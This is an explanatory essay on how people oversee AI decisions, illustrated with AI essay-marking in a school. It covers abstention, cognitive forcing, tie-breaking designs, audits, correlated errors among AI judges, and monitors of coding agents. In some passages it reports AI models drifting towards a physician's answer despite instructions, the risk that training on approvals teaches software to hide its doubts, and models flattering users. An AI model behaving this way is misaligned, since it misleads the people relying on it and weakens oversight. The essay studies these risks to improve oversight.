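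An AI can also decline to answer when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to this by having 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One AI advised on all eight. The other told participants that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions. Both advised on the last two.

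Among the people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% accepted the final advice from the selective AI, which was sometimes silent, compared with 38% for the AI that always advised. Those who got constant advice became less willing to take it as the session went on and found weighing it more tiring. For everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with the selective AI (68% against 73%), but the difference could be chance.

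All the advice in this experiment was sound, and the researchers chose at random when the AI would withhold it, so the results can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. In real use, an AI that abstains on doubtful cases should be wrong less often when it gives advice. But if abstention makes experienced reviewers more willing to accept the AI's advice, they may also accept more of the confident mistakes that remain.

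### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing is meant to stop people from adopting the AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. Depending on the version, they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

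The researchers reported accuracy on all meals and on the meals where the AI was wrong. The middle column of this table is calculated from those two figures.

| Picking the right ingredient | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing reduced agreement with the AI from 64% to 48% on meals where the AI was wrong, and more than tripled the share of those meals that people got right. But it also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on meals where the AI was right. There were three times as many of those, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong on only one meal in 20 and both effects had stayed the same size, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points.

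Even with forcing, people who saw the AI's suggestions did much worse on the cases it got wrong than people who saw no suggestions. Participants who trusted a design more and wanted to use it more also tended to do worse on these cases. A school that lets its teachers choose the design they like best may therefore end up with one that leads them to miss more errors.

Later results are no more encouraging. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer caught fewer errors than those who saw it first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians working through written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after the physician gave theirs, then summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

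Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for their answers before any AI help. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect gaps under ten points. Physicians did score higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither order improved on using its answers.

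The study also found a problem with asking the AI second. Physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI's answers shifted towards theirs, although it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Similarly, a teacher who types "I'd give this a 7, what do you think?" may get a 7 back and take it for independent confirmation. The software should produce its mark before it receives the teacher's.

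### A second person to break ties

People who answer first still have to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues propose giving that decision to someone else. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie by judging the case without the AI's influence. Some exam boards use a similar method, sending an exam to another marker when the human and machine marks differ widely.

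Suppose the judgement is whether an essay passes, each teacher is right 70% of the time, the software is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 essays:

| First teacher | Software | Essays | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 9.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 82.6 |

The second teacher sees the 38 disputed essays and gets 70% of them right. The final accuracy is about 83%, better than the software or either teacher alone.

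The catch rate and the wrong-override rate lead to the same conclusion. The method corrects a wrong result only if both teachers are right, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). It spoils a correct result only if both are wrong, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The ratio of the catch rate to the wrong-override rate is therefore 5.4. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases, the ratio must be above 4 for the method to improve accuracy. If the software were right 90% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 9, and the same two teachers would lower accuracy to about 87%.

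Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received explanations. It lost three, all on the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were hardly better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

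The tree did not gain accuracy by catching more errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who received the AI's advice after giving their own answer rejected it 80% of the time in the same situation. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the tie-breaker was much less likely to be right on them than the 70% assumed in the example.

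The tree made up for this when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who got the AI's advice directly gave up their own wrong answer only 34% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so there was more to gain from accepting its right answers than to lose from accepting its wrong ones. An organisation might therefore choose the tree for better overall results, unless its main concern is a rare and serious AI error.

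The method also requires more readings, because ties needed breaking in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At 38%, a school with 1,000 essays would need 1,380 readings instead of 1,000. It could give the disputed essays to its best markers, since the tree worked best with a strong tie-breaker. But nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie. A teacher who knows that an essay is disputed might read it more carefully, or might guess which answer came from the software.

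### Giving people only the uncertain cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for deciding which cases a person should see. It applies to yes-or-no judgements and needs an AI whose probabilities are well calibrated. The designer shows people the AI's probability on a range of cases, measures how often they decide correctly at each level, and compares this with how often the AI would be right alone. For example, if the AI gives an essay a 95% chance of deserving a pass, passing it automatically will be right 95% of the time. If teachers who see that probability are right only 90% of the time, the school should pass such essays automatically. If the AI gives a 60% chance and teachers who see it are right 75% of the time, the teachers should decide.

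Suppose the software is 95% accurate on 700 of 1,000 essays and 60% accurate on the other 300, which it marks as uncertain. The software alone would get 155 wrong (35 of the 700 and 120 of the 300). Teachers who reviewed every essay would get 145 wrong (70 + 75). If teachers reviewed only the uncertain 300, 110 results would be wrong (35 + 75), and the teachers would have far less to read.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on an online fact-checking task, with predictions from GPT-4o. People did worse than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they put too much weight on their own judgement. They also put less effort into those cases. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the rest. In a second experiment with five policies, the method predicted each policy's accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points.

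Once the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its predictions on the others made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still get some of the cases, but the results would be only negligibly better than with full automation.

The method assumes that people's accuracy at a given AI probability doesn't depend on which other cases they see. That held well enough in the experiment, but teachers who spend all day on difficult essays may tire. The method also counts every error equally unless the designer gives some more weight, as Horvitz's formula does. In the example, nobody reads the 35 essays that the software gets wrong with 95% confidence, so reviewers catch none of those errors.

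### Planted errors, training and accountability

A school could test its teachers by planting wrong marks for them to catch, but it would need a fair number of planted marks to measure the catch rate well. If a teacher catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If the teacher catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

Planted errors might also keep teachers looking for mistakes. If software gets one essay in 200 wrong, adding 500 wrongly marked essays to a batch of 10,000 would give the teacher a wrong mark about once in every 19 essays. But if more frequent errors mainly lower the teacher's threshold for overriding a mark, as the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues suggests, the teacher would probably override more correct marks as well. Before concluding that the planted errors had helped, the school would have to measure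 how often teachers overrode wrong marks and how often they overrode correct ones. It would also have to remove the planted essays before releasing results.

The case for training rests mainly on giving reviewers feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave everyone practice mazes with immediate answers, because participants in a pilot had behaved erratically until they became familiar with the AI. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of general training in using AI and still followed faulty advice. An afternoon of marking essays is therefore probably more useful than a course on automation bias. The exercise would mix essays that the school's own software had marked wrongly with ones it had marked correctly, and reveal the correct mark after each.

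Accountability might make people check more carefully. The nearest evidence comes from another of the maze experiments, in which people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they were paid more for a correct answer. Paying for accuracy rewards both catching errors and leaving correct answers alone, but accountability at work often penalizes one kind of mistake more than the other. If parents complain only about low marks, for example, the safest choice for a teacher is to raise them. A school could make accountability more balanced by having a colleague re-mark a random sample of the teacher's decisions, including approvals.

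### Which of the 18 guidelines hold up

The evidence supports guideline 2, on telling people how well a system works, especially if the designer states how often the system is wrong. It also supports guideline 10, on doing less when uncertain, provided that the system's confidence is accurate and reflects uncertainty about the case itself as well as about what the user wants. Neither guideline helps much with errors the system makes with high confidence.

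Guideline 11, on explaining why the system did what it did, needs the most qualification. An explanation that is quicker to check than the task is to do can help people reject wrong answers. Other explanations often just make people agree with the system more, so designers who can't offer a checkable explanation may do better to offer none. Guideline 4, on showing relevant information, is sound if it means showing reviewers the evidence. But in a hybrid confirmation tree, the AI's answer is relevant information that the screen has to hide from the people involved.

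Guideline 13, on learning from the user's behaviour, conflicts with the use of AI as a second opinion. Marking software that adapts to one teacher's habits will agree with that teacher more often, including on essays the teacher marks wrongly.

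## What can be done when a person cannot check every case?

The designs that help reviewers catch errors only work if the reviewer has time to look at a case and can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Case-by-case review fails when there are more cases than people can read attentively, or when the work is so long or specialised that people can't tell from reading it whether it is right.

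Software companies already have both problems, because AI writes code faster than people can review it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of those who answered the question and easier for 22%. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are self-reports, so they don't show how many more defects got through.

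Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test by Anthropic, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

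To check long or technical work, the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* used shortcuts, such as reading an agent's plan instead of its code or treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

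More time doesn't necessarily help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants made a first estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half also got an AI-written list of points to look into.

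People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. They each spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer the AI gave. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer in the later part of the study didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, someone checking a translation might confirm four of its five words and become more confident in the whole sentence, even though the fifth word is wrong.

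Another ten people did the research without any AI and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The AI may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones, but ten people are too few to be sure, and they weren't assigned to this group at random.

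In an earlier experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a language model that had got one of the four wrong. The people were right 71% of the time and the model 75%. They correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, and given their overall accuracy, they must have rejected about 18% of its correct answers. They therefore caught wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they rejected correct ones, but that ratio would have to exceed 3 for people to improve on a model that is right three times in four. The 37.5% also overstates how well people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the chat.

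Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers found no clear gain in overall accuracy.

### Why supervising agents may become harder

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that companies and policymakers tell users to check an agent's work but give them few means to do it. Users have to pursue their own goals, approve the agent's actions and foresee the consequences, all from a fast stream of plans, actions and explanations. Mitchell and colleagues also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using the agent takes away the practice that keeps people able to check it.

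They also describe a feedback loop that can arise because developers often use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. Suppose tired teachers approve 95% of marks that come with a confident summary, but only 85% of those that come with a list of doubts. A developer who treats approval as success will train the software to leave out the doubts, even though the teachers most needed to read them.

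Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise. They accept that better tools would help but argue that no interface can make up for an overlong shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is still limited, and they present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

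Their remedies fall into six groups, which a school could adapt as follows.

| Remedy | What a school might do |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Ask teachers what evidence would change their mind before they approve a fail |
| Choosing which decisions need a person | Let the agent finish routine steps, then present related changes together |
| Monitoring the reviewers | Plant errors, and check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
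| Training and practice | Have teachers mark some essays without the software |
| Workload | Schedule breaks and move teachers between tasks |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who can judge the work and don't benefit from approving it |

Monitoring has drawbacks, since it is a form of workplace surveillance and people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully. A teacher who knows that the school times reviews can leave each essay open for three minutes without reading it. An advantage of breaks, rotations and audits is that they don't rely on tired reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

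All of this takes staff time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, reports that most found supervision demanding even when their workload fell. It recommends that managers count supervision as work. It also suggests making mistakes easy to undo, so that people don't have to catch every problem in advance. A school could keep marks provisional for two weeks, which would give it time to correct errors before anyone relied on the marks.

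### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that oversight policies legitimise faulty algorithms. He proposes shifting the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

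The agency would first consider whether the use is acceptable. Green thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, they should too, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

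If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would then have to show that they can. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could oversee it as planned. It would also need a plan to monitor the oversight afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

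Finally, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technology. He admits that getting the public properly involved is an open problem.

None of the policies Green surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before deployment. He proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that human oversight is assumed not to work until the agency shows that it does. One reason for this caution, according to the EDPS, is that people may expect reviewers to catch every anomaly simply because reviewers are there.

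The proposal would also change who takes the blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led to a man's arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's rules, the chief would have had to defend the decision to adopt the system.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the agency should test reviewers at a realistic error rate where it can, and keep measuring their performance after it adopts the system.

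### What an audit can detect

Suppose an update doubles the error rate of a school's marking software from 5% to 10%. An independent marker re-marks 200 random essays without seeing the software's marks. On average, the marker would find 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the rate were still 5%, an audit would find 20 or more errors less than three times in 1,000, so finding 20 would give the school good reason to suspect a fault.

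A teacher who sees only 20 essays can expect one error before the update and two after it. But there is a 26% chance of seeing two or more at the old rate and a 39% chance of seeing one or none at the new rate, so even a teacher who recognised every error could hardly tell that anything had changed.

The school would have to decide in advance how many errors should trigger an investigation. If it chose 16 out of 200, it would detect the doubling about 86% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 4% of audits.

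An audit of the whole school can still miss a fault that affects a small group. If a tenth of the students write in a second language, only about 20 of the 200 essays will be theirs, so the auditor, like the single teacher, may see too few to notice the fault. The school would need a larger sample from that group.

Audits take a lot of work because somebody has to establish the correct marks. Between audits, the school can watch for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer monitors the AI for drift. A school could track the average mark and the share of essays the software flags as doubtful. These figures may also change because the students have changed, so an unusual figure is a reason to run an audit, not proof of a fault.

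Auditors can also use appeals, which aren't a random sample, but eight complaints about essays on the same question could lead them to a problem sooner.

### The people around the system

Banks argues that oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between those professionals and its developers, and between those professionals and the people their decisions affect. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who argue that expertise develops through people's dealings with one another and isn't simply something an individual possesses.

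In the audit example, if five teachers have each reviewed 20 essays, none of them alone has enough evidence to detect that the error rate has doubled. Together they have reviewed 100 essays, where they would expect 5 errors at the old rate and 10 at the new one. If the rate had not changed, they would see 10 or more errors only about 3% of the time. The teachers would have to recognise the errors and compare their results, and a developer could then tell them what the update had changed.

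Banks worries that confident scores discourage such conversations. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, which could make users less tolerant of criticism. Newman and colleagues found some support for her concern about conversations among developers, 62% of whom agreed that reviewing code now felt less like a chance to mentor its author, while 19% disagreed. But Banks offers a theory of oversight and does not measure how many more errors well-connected reviewers catch.

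### Using a second AI as the checker

An AI checker can review cases without getting tired. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse late in a session. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and these figures don't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, but 89% is still much higher than 13.6%.

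AI checkers can also be cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested AI judges on 5,003 judgements about student essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts. One judge, a classifier called Jev, made all the judgements in 29 seconds for about six cents.

The main problem is that AI systems often make the same mistakes. On the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore added little accuracy, at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cut-off.

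In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar overlap in the mistakes of three leading models from different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose two marking programs with that much overlap each decide whether 1,000 essays pass, and each gets 80 wrong. The school uses the first program's results and sends an essay to a teacher whenever the second disagrees.

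| | Independent errors | Errors shared at 7.7 times the chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Essays both programs get wrong | 6 | 49 |
| Essays sent to the teacher | 147 | 62 |
| Most errors the teacher could correct | 74 of 80 | 31 of 80 |

When the programs make the same errors, the teacher has less to read, but 49 students get a wrong result that both programs agree on. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because the teacher can correct up to 31 errors by reading only 62 essays, but the school can't treat agreement between the programs as proof that a result is correct.

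Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with this formula:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A group of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The main group of ten models had a correlation of 0.206, so it was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

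It isn't clear how a school should choose a checker with different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more of their errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors overlapped about as much between companies as within one. When they added weaker open models to the leading ones, they got more independent evidence, but on one of their two test sets the larger group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

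Another method is to look for contradictions. For example, a person can ask a model in separate questions whether an essay should pass and whether it should fail. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models can share an error and be consistent about it, so there is no contradiction to find.

People therefore still have to supply some correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The school could use the essays it re-marks for its audits as these examples, although it might take several audits to collect enough errors.

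A second AI doesn't necessarily relieve the reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it for reviewing didn't find it any easier to keep up. This may be because developers who were already overloaded were more likely to turn to AI.

### What about the student with the wrong mark?

The strongest objection to institutional oversight is that it monitors error rates, which does not help a student who deserved a 7 and received a 5. An audit can correctly find that the error rate is still 5% when this student is among the 5%. If the school has moved all its staff from reviewing marks to auditing them, nobody may be available to hear the student's complaint. Green accepts part of this objection, noting that automated decisions threaten people's ability to inspect and challenge what is decided about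 them, and that some decisions need a person's ethical judgement.

A school can combine the two kinds of oversight, and may not need extra time to do so. At five minutes per essay, reviewing 1,000 essays takes about 83 hours. If a careful blind re-mark takes 10 minutes, auditing 200 essays takes about 33 hours. The remaining 50 hours are enough for 100 half-hour appeals, in which a teacher can read the essay properly and talk to the student. Where the law requires a person to take part before a decision takes effect, as the GDPR often does, the school would also have to keep some review at that stage.

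Audits and appeals can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Students who don't suspect an error won't appeal, but if an audit shows that the software marks unfinished essays too harshly, the school can re-mark all of them. An audit can't reveal that a fire alarm interrupted a particular student, but the student can tell the teacher who hears the appeal.
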